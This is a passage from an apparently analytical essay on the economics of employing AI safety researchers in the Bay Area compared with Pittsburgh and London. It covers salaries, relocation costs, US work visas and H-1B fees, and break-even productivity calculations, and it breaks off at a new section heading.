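Other grants were much larger, because the fund aimed to pay new grantees about 70% of what they could earn in industry where they would be working. In April 2023 it gave one researcher $220,000 for a year and another $100,000 for two years. It also gave donors invented but typical examples of grants their money might fund. In one, a computer science PhD in a cheap area received $55,000 for a year's work, and in another, a machine learning PhD received $120,000. Companies pay more for machine learning, so the difference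 reflects industry salaries as well as living costs.

A grant seems to buy more time than the same money spent through an employer, though the real advantage is probably smaller than the table suggests. The junior researcher at a Berkeley nonprofit costs $202,400 a year, so $150,000 would pay for about nine months of work, compared with 12.6 months for an independent grantee. But the grantee has no operations coordinator, retirement contributions or catered meals, and has to spend some of the extra time on accounts and grant applications.

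### Researcher-years per $1 million

The last table shows how many years of work a nonprofit can buy with $1 million. The junior researcher's salary varies with rent and other living costs, so that it buys the same standard of living everywhere. The senior researcher earns $250,000 everywhere, as might happen if frontier labs would hire the person wherever they live. Operations coordinators earn the same as a junior researcher in the same place.

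The London costs include the employer's National Insurance, which is 15% of pay above £5,000. The table assumes benefits there cost only $10,000 for the junior researcher and $15,000 for the senior one, because the public health service covers most medical care. Desk prices are the same as those used for the grants.

| | Junior salary | Full cost, junior | Junior researcher-years per $1M | Same, if rents rise 20% | Senior researcher-years per $1M |
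|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | $154,000 | $254,000 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Berkeley | $114,000 | $202,000 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| London | $117,000 | $203,000 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Pittsburgh | $90,000 | $166,000 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.9 |

For junior staff, $1 million buys about 50% more work in Pittsburgh than in San Francisco. Moving from San Francisco to Berkeley achieves nearly half of that gain. London and Berkeley are too close to rank, given how many of the figures in the London column are assumptions.

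If rents rise 20% and employers raise pay enough to fully cover the increase, a San Francisco employer can fund about 8% fewer junior researcher-years, compared with 5–6% fewer in Berkeley and London and 4% fewer in Pittsburgh.

Moving the senior researcher's job from San Francisco to Pittsburgh saves only about $20,000 on a full cost of more than $360,000, mostly because operations staff are cheaper there. The savings on senior staff are substantial only if their salaries fall too. For example, if a London nonprofit could pay the senior researcher 20% less, as Anthropic does with its fellows there, $1 million would fund 3.3 years of work instead of 2.8.

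## The cost of moving to the Bay Area from elsewhere in the US or from abroad

Moving to the Bay Area has a one-time cost on top of monthly rent, and most of it is due before the first paycheck. A single person moving from Pittsburgh to Berkeley needs roughly $12,000, and a family moving from London needs about $20,000. The family may lose much more than that if the new hire's partner has to give up a job.

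### What a move costs

Both households in the table rent at Berkeley's median for new tenants. Most of the other figures are assumptions. The single person rents a one-bedroom, ships a car and loses two weeks' pay between jobs. The couple have a toddler, rent a two-bedroom and use public transit, and the employee loses a month's pay. The partner earned £45,000 a year in London, or about $4,000 a month after tax, and can't legally work in the United States during the first year.

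| | Single person from Pittsburgh | Couple with a toddler from London |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | $300 | $1,800 |
| Temporary housing | $1,500 | $4,000 |
| Deposit | $2,280 | $3,070 |
| First month's rent | $2,280 | $3,070 |
| Shipping belongings | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| Shipping a car, or transit | $1,500 | $200 |
| A last month's rent on the old home | $1,370 | $2,400 |
| Visa applications for the family | None | $600 |
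| Bills before the first paycheck | $11,730 | $20,140 |
| Employee's lost pay | $2,800 | $5,500 |
| Partner's lost pay in the first year | None | $48,000 |
| Nursery fees saved in the first year | None | −$16,000 |
| Total cost of the move | $9,970 | $51,500 |

The total excludes the deposit, which the landlord should eventually return, and the first month's rent, which is an ordinary housing cost. But the household must have the money for both upfront. California limits most deposits to one month's rent, although some small landlords can ask for two.

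Someone who arrives with two suitcases and rents a furnished room in Berkeley could spend as little as about $3,150 on a flight, a deposit and the first month's rent. In San Francisco, the deposit and first month's rent on a typical advertised one-bedroom come to $8,360, about $3,800 more than in Berkeley. A couple might also need a car, and a used one could easily add $10,000. Newcomers without an American credit history may struggle to borrow the money.

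For the couple, the partner's lost pay matters more than everything else combined, even after subtracting the childcare fees they save. If the visa let the partner work, a $70,000 job would bring in about $42,000 after 40% tax. Full-time childcare at an assumed $2,500 a month would take $30,000 of that, leaving $12,000. A couple without children would keep all $42,000, so a visa that stops the partner from working costs them more in the short run. Parents may still care a lot about the right to work, because several years out of a career can reduce later pay.

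Rent affects only part of the cost of moving, and company pay hardly affects that cost. If Berkeley rents rose 20%, the single person would need about $900 more upfront.

### What employers cover

METR's *Head of People* listing offers a relocation stipend for moving to the Bay Area, health and dental insurance for dependents, and help from an immigration lawyer. OpenAI offers new safety researchers relocation assistance. Neither listing gives an amount or mentions a partner's lost pay or childcare. The insurance could be worth a lot to the family from London, since a partner who can't work can't get insurance through a job. A fellow with free housing avoids the deposit and first month's rent.

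Federal tax law treats relocation payments as income, even when the employer pays the moving company directly. Congress suspended the old exemption in 2018 and made the change permanent in 2025, with exceptions for members of the armed forces and some intelligence staff. California kept its own exemption after 2018, so state income tax may not apply.

At a marginal tax rate of 40%, a $10,000 stipend leaves the employee with $6,000, which covers about 60% of the single person's costs. Covering all of them would take a stipend of about $16,600, and payroll tax would bring the employer's total to nearly $17,900. If California's exemption applies, the employee keeps closer to $7,000 of a $10,000 stipend.

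A nonprofit could solve part of the problem more cheaply by lending new hires the deposit and first month's rent, which would most help those with no savings. The single person would need to borrow $4,560 and could repay it over a few months. The loan would cost the nonprofit little unless the person left without repaying it.

### Visas

American citizens and permanent residents can start work when they arrive. Most other people need an employer or another sponsor to get a visa, and the type of visa affects when they can start, which employers they can work for and whether their partner can work.

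The H-1B is the main American visa for skilled workers. It is for jobs that require at least a bachelor's degree in a specific field, and it can last up to six years. The government can issue 65,000 new ones a year, plus 20,000 for people with a master's degree or higher from an American university. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), a proposed rule from the Department of Homeland Security, describes how an employer gets one:

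1. The employer registers the candidate, normally in March, for a fee that the visa services company Alma puts at $215.
2. If there are more candidates than visas, the government holds a lottery. Since February 2026 the lottery has favored better-paid jobs. A candidate at the highest of four local wage levels gets four entries, and one at the lowest gets one.
3. An employer whose candidate wins has at least 90 days to file a full petition.
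4. The job can start on October 1 at the earliest.

When DHS adopted the new lottery, it estimated that candidates at the highest wage level would have about a 61% chance of selection and those at the lowest about 15%, which helps frontier labs because they pay high salaries. But if a lab makes an offer in April, just after registration closes, it has to wait about 18 months for the person to start, and the person can start then only if they are selected in the following year's lottery.

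Cap-exempt employers can file an H-1B petition at any time without entering the lottery. They include universities, nonprofits affiliated with them, and nonprofit and government research organizations. METR says in several job listings that it can probably sponsor a cap-exempt H-1B.

METR said in an older job listing that it could skip the visa lottery because it was a nonprofit, but nonprofit status alone isn't enough. Its research gives it a stronger claim to the exemption. A charity that mainly runs a coworking space, a venue or a fellowship would have a harder time qualifying. The job can matter too, as METR warns that it can't get a visa for every role or candidate, and in the older listing it gave non-technical staff only a small chance of sponsorship. An operations coordinator from abroad may therefore be unable to get a visa to work at an organization that could get one for a researcher.

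An employer that hires someone on an H-1B visa has to pay at least the going rate for the job in the area. A Bay Area nonprofit that wants to hire a junior engineer from abroad for $90,000 may therefore have to offer more.

A cap-exempt H-1B visa makes it harder for its holder to accept a job at an employer subject to the cap. Someone who joined METR on one and then got a $750,000 offer from a frontier lab would normally have to go through the visa lottery before moving. This helps the nonprofit keep staff, but only by limiting their choices, and it is least effective with the best-known researchers, who may qualify for an O-1 visa.

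The O-1 visa is for people with extraordinary ability in their field. A researcher can qualify with a major international award or by meeting at least three of eight criteria, such as influential original work, scholarly articles, reviewing other people's work and high pay. The O-1 has no lottery or yearly limit. The first visa lasts up to three years, and the holder can extend it. A researcher with several well-cited papers has a reasonable chance of qualifying, but a recent graduate usually doesn't. A lawyer may need weeks to assemble the evidence.

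The J-1 visa is for exchange visitors, including research scholars, interns and trainees. The State Department must approve the sponsor, which is often a university, so a safety nonprofit usually needs an approved partner. The visa suits a temporary research visit better than a permanent job. Some J-1 holders must spend two years in their home country, or get a waiver, before they can switch to an H-1B or become permanent residents.

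The next table compares the four. The fees are the standard government charges for an employer's application and exclude lawyers' fees. The times are rough estimates that assume the employer pays another $2,965 for fast processing where it exists and the person doesn't wait long for an interview at an American consulate. Each family member pays about $200 for a visa, and a 2025 law may add $250 to that.

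| | Ordinary H-1B | Cap-exempt H-1B | O-1 | J-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical candidate | Engineer at a frontier lab | Researcher at METR or a university | Researcher with a strong publication record | Visiting researcher or intern |
| Government fees | $3,600 | $960 for a research nonprofit | $530 for a nonprofit, $1,655 for a large company | $220, plus the sponsor's charges |
| Time from offer to start | 6 to 18 months, if the person wins the lottery | 2 to 4 months | 2 to 5 months | 1 to 4 months |
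| Can a spouse work? | Not usually | Not usually | No | Yes, with a work permit |

An H-1B holder's spouse can generally apply for a work permit only once the holder is far along in the process of getting permanent residence, which can take years. A J-1 holder's spouse can apply after arriving, but the permit may take several months. The family from London could therefore be better off with the J-1, even though it is less secure for the employee. A partner who qualifies for their own visa can avoid the wait for a work permit, but then two people need sponsors.

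### The $100,000 H-1B payment

President Trump's September 2025 proclamation, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (Federal Register, 2025), required employers to pay $100,000 with many new H-1B petitions. According to the White House's *H-1B FAQ* (2025), the payment applied from September 21 to lottery petitions and any other new petitions, including those from cap-exempt employers.

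The main exception was for people already in the United States. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports official guidance that an employer didn't owe the $100,000 payment if the worker changed to an H-1B or extended one without leaving the country. METR could have hired a foreign student who had just finished a doctorate at Berkeley without paying it, but would have owed it for a similar person living in London. Alma cites court filings showing that fewer than 100 employers had paid before a judge blocked the charge.

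On June 8, 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the $100,000 H-1B fee was an unlawful tax (Pavithran, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*). The government was able to charge the fee again from June 12 until an appeals court ended that on July 24 (University of Michigan, *$100,000 H-1B Fee Invalidated*, 2026). DHS then said it strongly disagreed with the decision but would stop collecting the fee while the ruling stood (Adams and Reese, *Yet Another $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee Update*, 2026).

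In September Trump extended the proclamation imposing the $100,000 H-1B fee until September 21, 2027. On September 30 a second judge, in Oakland, blocked the fee because the agencies hadn't followed the required rule-making procedure. Ramesh (2026) confirms in *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked* that the government wasn't collecting it at that point.

A cap-exempt employer therefore doesn't have to pay while the court orders stand, but it could have to if the government wins on appeal. The government has some chance of winning, since another federal judge upheld the payment in December 2025. DHS says it would collect the money if the Massachusetts order were lifted, but it's unclear whether that would include payments for petitions filed in the meantime. A nonprofit hiring from abroad should probably keep money in reserve or ask its funders whether they would cover the payment.

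In August 2026 DHS proposed a separate, permanent fee of $103,265 for petitions that go through the lottery. Cap-exempt employers would not pay it. The proposal was still in rule-making at the start of October. The USCIS bulletin *DHS Proposes Additional H-1B Fee* (2026) lists certain nonprofit research organizations among those that wouldn't pay, and the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that other nonprofits would. If both charges applied, an ordinary employer hiring from abroad would owe $203,265, and a cap-exempt one would owe $100,000.

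DHS argues that these employers can afford its fee because the median H-1B worker earns $133,000 a year and could earn about $798,000 over six years. The argument is more convincing for a frontier lab than for a small charity. The fee would be about 14% of a researcher's $750,000 total annual compensation but 91% of a junior employee's $114,000 salary. The charity would also lose most of the fee's value if the employee left after a year.

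If the fee takes effect, cap-exempt nonprofits will gain an advantage in hiring junior people from abroad, whom a lab might not consider worth another $103,265. The advantage will be much smaller for senior researchers, because a lab that already pays them $750,000 a year can afford the fee or use an O-1 visa, which neither charge covers. Without either charge, employers typically pay $2,000 to $5,000 in H-1B fees, according to Geo News' *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026).

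### Why leaving home costs more than the bill

If moving cost only $10,000, many more people would move for higher pay. An extra $10,000 a year for 20 years is worth about $125,000 today at a 5% discount rate, more than twelve times the single person's moving costs. Yet most people who could earn more elsewhere stay where they are.

In *The Effect of Expected Income on Individual Migration Decisions*, Kennan and Walker (2011) tried to measure what keeps people from moving. They studied white men whose education had ended with high school, using a survey that followed young American men from 1979. Fewer than 3% of the men they studied moved to another state in a typical year.

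In the model, each man compares his own state with every other state once a year. For each one he considers:

- what he expects to earn there over the coming years
- how much he likes the climate, and whether the state is his home
- the cost of moving, which depends on his age, the distance and whether he has lived there before
- a random amount for everything else that makes the place better or worse for him that year, such as a new relationship or a quarrel with a boss

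He then chooses the state with the highest total. Kennan and Walker looked for the moving costs that best explained who moved, where they went and who stayed. Leaving out the random amounts, the cost for the average mover was about $312,000 in 2010 dollars, or well over $450,000 at today's prices.

The estimate is larger than any bill a mover actually pays. It is closer to the compensation a person would need if someone else made them move, with no choice of place or year. It includes leaving friends and family, finding a new doctor, and anything else that keeps people from moving for higher pay.

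People who choose to move face a far lower cost, because they tend to go when something pushes them out or draws them to a particular place. Once Kennan and Walker included the random amounts, the average cost of the moves people actually made was about −$80,000, meaning that the typical mover gained from moving even before counting any increase in pay. Moves back home helped pull the average down.

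A safety nonprofit's relocation stipend is more likely to persuade people who already want to live in the Bay Area. A researcher who applies for a job in Berkeley has probably already decided that living there would be tolerable or even attractive, perhaps because friends are there, so a stipend that covers the bills may be enough. If a London nonprofit wanted to move its whole staff to Berkeley, it would be asking people who had never chosen to go, and many would probably refuse even a very generous stipend. A recruiter would face the same problem in persuading a settled researcher in Pittsburgh to apply.

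The exact dollar figures probably don't apply to AI safety researchers, because most of them have degrees and American graduates move between states more often than people who stopped at high school. The model also can't separate a real cost of moving from ignorance or habit. Someone who never heard about a better job in another state looks the same in the data as someone who heard about it and didn't want to leave their parents.

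Someone who was happy to move to the Bay Area at 25 may want to leave at 32, when they have a child or an ill parent. A nonprofit that pays only for that first move may then lose them, and a rent-controlled apartment won't make up for being far from home.

### Moving without a job

Some people in the effective altruism movement have urged others to come to the Bay Area for a summer even without a job offer. They argue that visitors meet possible employers, advisers and funders, and see for themselves that people like them start ambitious projects. They think this is hard to appreciate from a distance, even after reading about it.

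Critics replied that few people can afford to try. Someone with a job has to quit, and may feel bound by promises to colleagues. Most students have no income to live on. If only people with savings or wealthy parents can take the risk, the field will select for them, whether or not they are the best researchers.

One critic guessed, as an illustration, that a promising newcomer might have a 60% chance of finding a good full-time job within a month. Those odds look attractive on average, but the 40% who fail may have spent all their savings and may not yet have friends close enough to help them.

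Savings affect a newcomer's chance of finding a job as well as the harm from not finding one. Suppose a newcomer arrives with $6,000 and takes a room in Berkeley. The flight, deposit and first month's rent cost $3,150, and other basics cost $1,330 a month. After paying the second month's rent, the newcomer has $95 left and can't afford a flight home. Someone with $30,000 could stay for about ten months. If the chance of finding a job were 60% every month, that person would have an 84% chance of finding one within two months and 94% within three. The true increase is smaller, because people who don't find a job in the first month are probably weaker candidates or have looked in the wrong places. But the newcomer with $30,000 would still be more likely to get a job than an equally good researcher with $6,000.

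The risk also depends on what a person gives up. A student who would otherwise be idle for the summer pays only the living costs. A junior employee who quits a $90,000 job also loses about $16,700 in take-home pay over three months, and may need more time after going home to find another job.

The usual reply to concerns about the cost of moving is that promising people can get a grant. Coefficient Giving's "Career development and transition funding" is the clearest example. It supports people from any country who want to work on reducing catastrophic risks, and can fund unpaid internships, independent study and career exploration. Its suggested applicants include a management consultant who takes three months to explore options and apply for jobs. The form is short, with two statements of up to 250 words and a rough budget, and Coefficient Giving aims to decide within six weeks.

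At least one past grant paid for something close to a trial move. It covered Bryce Cai's living expenses for a transition into AI safety, as well as a week's visit to Constellation in Berkeley. Cai soon got an internship at the nonprofit SecureBio, which led to a full-time job. Cai estimates that the transition would have taken several months longer without the grant.

The reply is partly right. A person with a good plan and no savings can apply for a grant to cover a summer in Berkeley before leaving home, and the program favors people who can't get enough funding elsewhere. But it doesn't list speculative moves to the Bay Area as a category or give its acceptance rate. If it is as selective as the Long-Term Future Fund was, about 70% of applicants still won't have a safety net.

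Grants also favor certain applicants, even if not those with savings. Coefficient Giving particularly wants people who have already thought deeply about catastrophic risks. It profiles four past recipients, including a former Microsoft engineer, someone who was finishing a master's degree at Harvard, and Cai, who had co-founded a startup backed by the investor Y Combinator. The fourth, Cecil Abungu, moved from constitutional law into AI governance and would probably have needed other work to pay for a doctorate without a grant. A funder naturally picks its best stories, so the profiles are weak evidence about the typical recipient. Still, they suggest that a talented person with no savings, no impressive job and no contacts in the field could find it hard to get a grant.

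The claim that the field selects for wealth is plausible, but nobody knows how large the effect is. Programs could easily find out by asking applicants how many months they could live on their savings, then comparing those who came to the Bay Area with those who decided not to.

People moving from abroad need permission to work as well as money. Someone who comes for the summer as a visitor can meet people and attend interviews but can't start a job, so even if they get an offer, they may have to fly home and wait several months for a visa.

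## When the extra cost of the Bay Area is worth paying

People who defend the Bay Area's cost usually argue that good work is worth far more than the salary paid for it. In one version from 2025, a person's work is assumed to be worth ten times their salary and to be 10% more valuable in San Francisco, because funders and AI companies are nearby. On those numbers, living elsewhere supposedly makes sense only if it cuts costs by 90%.

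That is right only if the money saved would do little good elsewhere. If that money could hire another equally good person, a cut of about 9% is enough.

### Two answers from the same numbers

Take a person who costs $100,000 a year in San Francisco and does work there worth $1 million. Suppose first that good people are scarce and the funder has more money than it can use well. Elsewhere, the same person's work is worth $1 million ÷ 1.1, or about $909,000, so leaving loses $91,000 of value. The move pays off only if it saves more than $91,000 of the $100,000, a cut of about 91%. (If the tenfold figure describes work done elsewhere, San Francisco raises its value to $1.1 million, and the person would have to work for free elsewhere to justify leaving.)

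Now suppose the funder has a fixed budget of $1 million and plenty of good applicants. It can hire 10 people in San Francisco at $100,000 each, and their work is worth $10 million in total. People elsewhere each produce $909,000 of work, so the funder would need 11 of them to match that total. It can afford 11 if each costs about $90,900, or 9.1% less than in San Francisco. This threshold would stay the same if everyone's work were worth twice as much.

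If the Bay Area makes the work 10% more valuable, a funder with a fixed budget should move a job to Pittsburgh when that saves more than 9%, and a funder with money to spare should move it only when that saves more than 91%. Using the full costs worked out earlier, a junior researcher costs 18% less in Pittsburgh than in Berkeley and 35% less than in San Francisco, so the first funder should put the job in Pittsburgh and the second should keep it in the Bay Area. A senior researcher who earns $250,000 in either place costs only 3% less in Pittsburgh than in Berkeley and 5% less than in San Francisco, so both funders should keep that job in the Bay Area.

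The break-even productivity gain is how much more valuable a person's work must be in the Bay Area for the extra cost to pay off:

break-even gain = m × (Bay Area cost − cost elsewhere) ÷ value of the work elsewhere

Here m is the value a dollar would produce in its next best use. The formula gives the gain at which the value added by being in the Bay Area (the gain times the value of the work) equals the value given up (m times the extra cost). If a spare dollar would produce only a dollar of value, m is 1. If spare money would hire an equally good person elsewhere, m is the value of that person's work divided by their cost, and the formula simplifies to Bay Area cost ÷ cost elsewhere − 1.

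The table compares the Bay Area with Pittsburgh. The last column assumes that the work is worth ten times its full cost there.

| | Extra cost per year | Break-even gain, fixed budget | Break-even gain, money to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researcher, San Francisco | $88,000 | 53% | 5.3% |
| Junior researcher, Berkeley | $36,000 | 22% | 2.2% |
| Senior researcher, San Francisco | $20,000 | 6% | 0.6% |
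| Senior researcher, Berkeley | $11,000 | 3% | 0.3% |

Many funders are somewhere in between. If a dollar would otherwise produce $3 of value, the junior researcher in San Francisco has to be 16% more productive.

Rent and other living costs explain nearly all of the junior researcher's extra cost. The senior researcher's figures assume the same pay in both cities. If the senior researcher would accept 20% less in Pittsburgh, the break-even gain for Berkeley on a fixed budget rises from 3% to 21%. The case for basing a senior researcher in the Bay Area therefore depends more on how much the labs' offers affect pay elsewhere than on rent.

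### What the work is worth

Nobody has measured whether a researcher's work is worth ten times its cost. A grant shows only that a funder thought the work was worth at least its cost. The multiple matters a lot when money is plentiful. If a junior researcher's work is worth only twice its cost, the break-even gain in San Francisco rises from 5.3% to 27%.

The tenfold figure is easiest to believe for grantmakers. In a late 2025 job listing, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, Coefficient Giving said its technical safety team had three grantmakers and expected to give away more than $130 million that year. If one of them made their share of the grants 0.1% more useful, the gain would more than cover an extra $30,000 a year for the Bay Area. A research engineer who fixes evaluation code influences far less money, and the value of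 their work is hard to estimate.

The argument also weighs a benefit to the world against a cost to one person. If living in San Francisco improves a junior employee's work, a funder has a reason to pay the employee more, but the improvement doesn't help the employee cover rent unless the salary rises.

### How large the gain is

The best evidence on how location affects productivity comes from patents. *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021) tracks 109,846 American inventors over time. When inventors moved to a city with many others in their field, they produced more and better patents. Comparing the same person before and after a move helps rule out the possibility that big clusters just attract better inventors.

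An inventor in a cluster twice as large produces only about 5% more patents a year, so a 10% gain requires a cluster roughly four times as large. The Bay Area's machine learning cluster is probably at least four times as large as those in most American cities. It may not be four times as large as the one in London, which has a large safety community of its own.

The patents date from before 2008, when working with people in other cities was harder, so the effect may be smaller now. Patents are also a poor stand-in for safety research. A researcher near the labs could produce more papers but be drawn toward problems the labs already care about. However, Moretti also found that inventors make the people around them more productive, and a calculation for one person omits that benefit. A gain of 5–15% seems reasonable for a researcher who moves from a city with few others in the field, but this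 is a guess.

Coefficient Giving's pay policy gives a rough idea of what one employer thinks location is worth. Its mid-2026 listing for *Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)* offers up to $416,000 in San Francisco or Washington and 10% less elsewhere, a difference of up to $41,600. One of the two teams hiring prefers people in the Bay Area, so it presumably expects them to be worth the extra money. But both teams are open to candidates elsewhere, and the technical safety team already had three people in London in 2025, so Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to think distance harms grantmaking very much.

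In July 2026, effective altruists debated whether people who can mostly work remotely should live in expensive cities. The writer who started the debate had bought a one-bedroom flat in Sheffield, England, for £70,000 (about $92,000), less than two years' rent on a typical advertised one-bedroom in San Francisco. The writer argued that saving money on housing lets people take risks, such as starting an organization that might fail.

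The writer also said that many friends in expensive hubs make little use of them, working from home most days, going to two events a month or fewer, and barely talking to anyone in coworking spaces. Someone replied that two events a month is a lot, and that a few conversations a week add up over a year. If 20 events a year were the only benefit of living in the Bay Area, each would have to be worth about $1,800 to justify a junior researcher's extra cost in Berkeley, or $4,400 in San Francisco. One conversation that changes a research project could easily be worth that, but most events probably don't lead to one.

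Another participant was spending a few months in San Francisco and estimated that it cost only about $1,100 a month more than a cheaper place in Europe. More than half of the difference went to a coworking office. They slept in a very cheap shared flat and lived on beans, protein powder and leftovers from the office. They thought the office made them much more productive, but weren't confident that this was worth $1,100 a month.

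Covering that $1,100 a month would cost an employer about $18,000 a year if it paid $600 a month for the office directly and raised the person's salary enough to cover the other $500 after tax. For a junior researcher whose full cost elsewhere is $166,000, the break-even gain on a fixed budget would be 11%, compared with 53% for one who wants an ordinary one-bedroom, so the living arrangements a person will accept can matter more than the city they choose.

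### How long it lasts, and for whom

The writer in Sheffield thinks people overestimate the benefit of living in a hub, especially after the first one to three months. This is plausible, because a newcomer meets many useful people in the first few weeks and can stay in touch with them after leaving.

When a benefit fades, its average can make a long stay look better than it is. Suppose a junior researcher in Berkeley is 20% more productive for three months and 2% more productive after that. The average gain over the first year is 6.5%, well above the 2.2% needed when money is plentiful. But the gain in each of the last nine months is only 2%, so the researcher should have left after the third month, unless moving back would cost more than the small loss from staying.

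Others in the debate found that the benefit lasts. One person who returned to Melbourne after several years in Oxford and London suspected that their impact had dropped a lot, even though they still went to conferences once or twice a year. They missed deeper connections and chance conversations. Melbourne's time difference also makes meetings harder to arrange, so someone who moves from Berkeley to Pittsburgh would probably lose less.

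The benefit varies even more by job. The Sheffield writer made exceptions for people who are early in their careers, whose team already works in one place, or who lose motivation when working alone, and for some people in AI safety who need to hear local news quickly. A researcher whose five closest colleagues work together in Berkeley could easily lose more than 10% by leaving. An operations coordinator for the Berkeley office may have to be there to do the job, while a bookkeeper could work from almost anywhere.

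Newcomers may gain the most from living near others in the field, but their extra cost is also the largest relative to their pay, which is a problem for funders. Fellowships are a sensible response because they pay for housing during the months when a newcomer is likely to learn the most, and the person is then free to go home.

### Which case holds in 2026

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, has plenty of money for the field. Its division for catastrophic risks, including AI, expects to spend well over $1 billion in 2026 and possibly several times as much in later years. In its listing for researchers, the division calls hiring "the binding constraint". The technical safety team already had too few grantmakers in 2025 to investigate every promising proposal, and had to pass some over. For these teams, saving $40,000 by hiring someone slightly less effective would be a mistake.

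Even more money may come from Anthropic and its staff. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, puts the charitable commitments at about $144 billion at the share price on November 23. They come in three parts:

- a company fund holding 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion
- shares that employees have pledged, worth roughly $21 billion
- the company's matching donations, worth roughly $49 billion

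Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but they can change their minds.

Little of this money can reach a safety nonprofit yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Some donations will go first into donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity but don't have to pay any out in a given year. The company fund has no timetable. Donors may also prefer other causes, such as global health or animal welfare. Anthropic's announced gifts include $50 million for Bay Area nonprofits, with a food bank and a winter shelter among the first recipients.

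*The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) gives the most widely cited estimate of the total. In May, Ransohoff counted about $220 billion held by the OpenAI Foundation, $90 billion pledged by Anthropic's founders and $60 billion from its employees' giving program. If donors spent 10% of that each year, American philanthropy would grow by $37 billion a year. If both companies doubled in value and donors spent 15%, the increase would be around $100 billion a year.

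The shares have since risen in value. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI has been seeking, its foundation's 26% stake would be worth $325 billion. With the Anthropic founders' $112 billion and about $70 billion from employees and matching, the total would be roughly $510 billion, and 10% of that each year would be $51 billion.

Donors may spend much more slowly than Ransohoff's 10%. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, one participant points out that wealthy people have tended to give away only 1–1.5% a year, even during earlier waves of philanthropy. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 10% applies to money already meant for charity, and American foundations pay out 5–9% a year on average. But even 1% of $510 billion is about $5 billion, and a tenth of that going to AI safety would exceed the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed in 2025.

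EA Funds argues that the field has too few organizations to spend the coming money, and too few founders to start them. Many fellowships and courses already find and train people, but there is much less help for those who want to start an organization. If that's right, even a large supply of junior applicants doesn't justify choosing the cheapest city. A nonprofit with money to spare but only two people who can manage newcomers should put the newcomers where they will do their best work, which is probably near those two managers.

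Expecting more money later is also a reason to spend more now. A dollar saved in 2026 might achieve less in 2028, when much more funding would be available. EA Funds wants AI funders to follow the example of Coefficient Giving, which raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion partly because it expected more funding in later years. But if share prices fall before that money arrives, nonprofits could be left with salaries and leases they can't afford.

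Some organizations are still short of money. Lightcone Infrastructure wanted $2 million for 2026, and its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* page showed $1,457,155 by June, though the page may leave out some gifts. That is only about $57,000 above the minimum of roughly $1.4 million that Habryka expected Lightcone would need to avoid shutting down. He says several large funders still think well of Lightcone but can't support it for political or institutional reasons. A billion dollars at Coefficient Giving therefore does little to help Lightcone, which has to weigh an extra $36,000 for a junior employee in Berkeley against everything else it could buy.

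Independent researchers and people with a new project often face the fixed-budget case too. Unless the funder is willing to give more to someone who lives in the Bay Area, a person with a $25,000 grant needs a gain of 22% or more to justify renting an ordinary one-bedroom in Berkeley. Very few people can expect that, except perhaps for a short time at the start.

For senior researchers and grantmakers at well-funded organizations, the Bay Area is probably worth the extra cost in 2026. The case is less clear for junior staff at those organizations in San Francisco, where justifying the extra cost takes a gain of 5.3% even if their work is worth ten times its cost. The gain required in Berkeley is less than half that, so a well-funded nonprofit that can choose between the two cities should usually put its junior staff in Berkeley.

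### Living there or visiting

A researcher who lives in Pittsburgh could make four one-week trips to Berkeley a year. If each trip costs $2,000 for flights, a room and meals, the total is $8,000, compared with $36,000 in extra costs for a junior researcher who lives in Berkeley. The visiting researcher might also lose a day of work per trip, or about 1.7% of the working year in total.

On a fixed budget, the trips pay off if they make a junior researcher about 6.5% more productive before counting the lost days. Living in Berkeley would have to make the researcher 22% more productive to pay off. If living there raised productivity by only 10%, it wouldn't be worth the cost, but trips that produced two-thirds of that gain would be.

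Visits look like a worse substitute for living in Berkeley when money is plentiful. If a junior researcher's work is worth ten times its cost, a 10% gain from living in Berkeley is worth $166,000 a year, or $130,000 after subtracting the extra cost. Four visits would have to provide nearly all of the 10% gain to match that, because they save little compared with the value of the work.

A senior researcher whose pay would be the same in both cities saves no money by visiting instead of living in Berkeley. Four trips cost about $14,000 a year, including $6,000 for lost days, while living in Berkeley adds $11,000. The researcher may still prefer to visit to avoid the costs of moving.

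The July debate left open how much of the benefit visitors get. One participant who had lived both in hubs and away from them thought a few conferences a year and regular online contact could provide most of the useful connections, except in jobs that depend heavily on networking. The person in Melbourne disagreed. Both may be right about their own work, since it is easier to keep up with existing contacts from a distance than to make new ones.

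For newcomers, one long stay is probably better than several short trips. Three months in a Berkeley room would cost about $8,000 on top of rent at home, including a return flight, a desk and higher prices for other basics. That is the same as the four trips, but it gives about 60 working days near others in the field instead of 16. It would also cover the period when the writer in Sheffield thinks a hub is most useful. Three months away is much harder for a parent with a child in school, who may have to settle for the one-week trips.

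## Whether funders who pay Bay Area costs reinforce concentration there

Berkeley is useful to safety researchers largely because other safety researchers are there, and many of them live on money from the same few funders. A funder who pays Bay Area costs may therefore be helping to create the advantage that makes those costs seem worth paying. The argument has four steps:

1. Funders cover the higher cost of working in the Bay Area.
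2. People and organizations locate there because funders cover it.
3. Each arrival makes the area more useful to the next person.
4. The payments therefore keep the field concentrated there.

If this is right, weighing the cost and benefit of one job at a time is misleading. The break-even formula assumes that a researcher's colleagues are already in Berkeley, although the funder's other grants may have brought them there. The main rival explanation is that people come for the frontier labs and for one another, and would still come if funders paid the same everywhere.

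### What grants pay for

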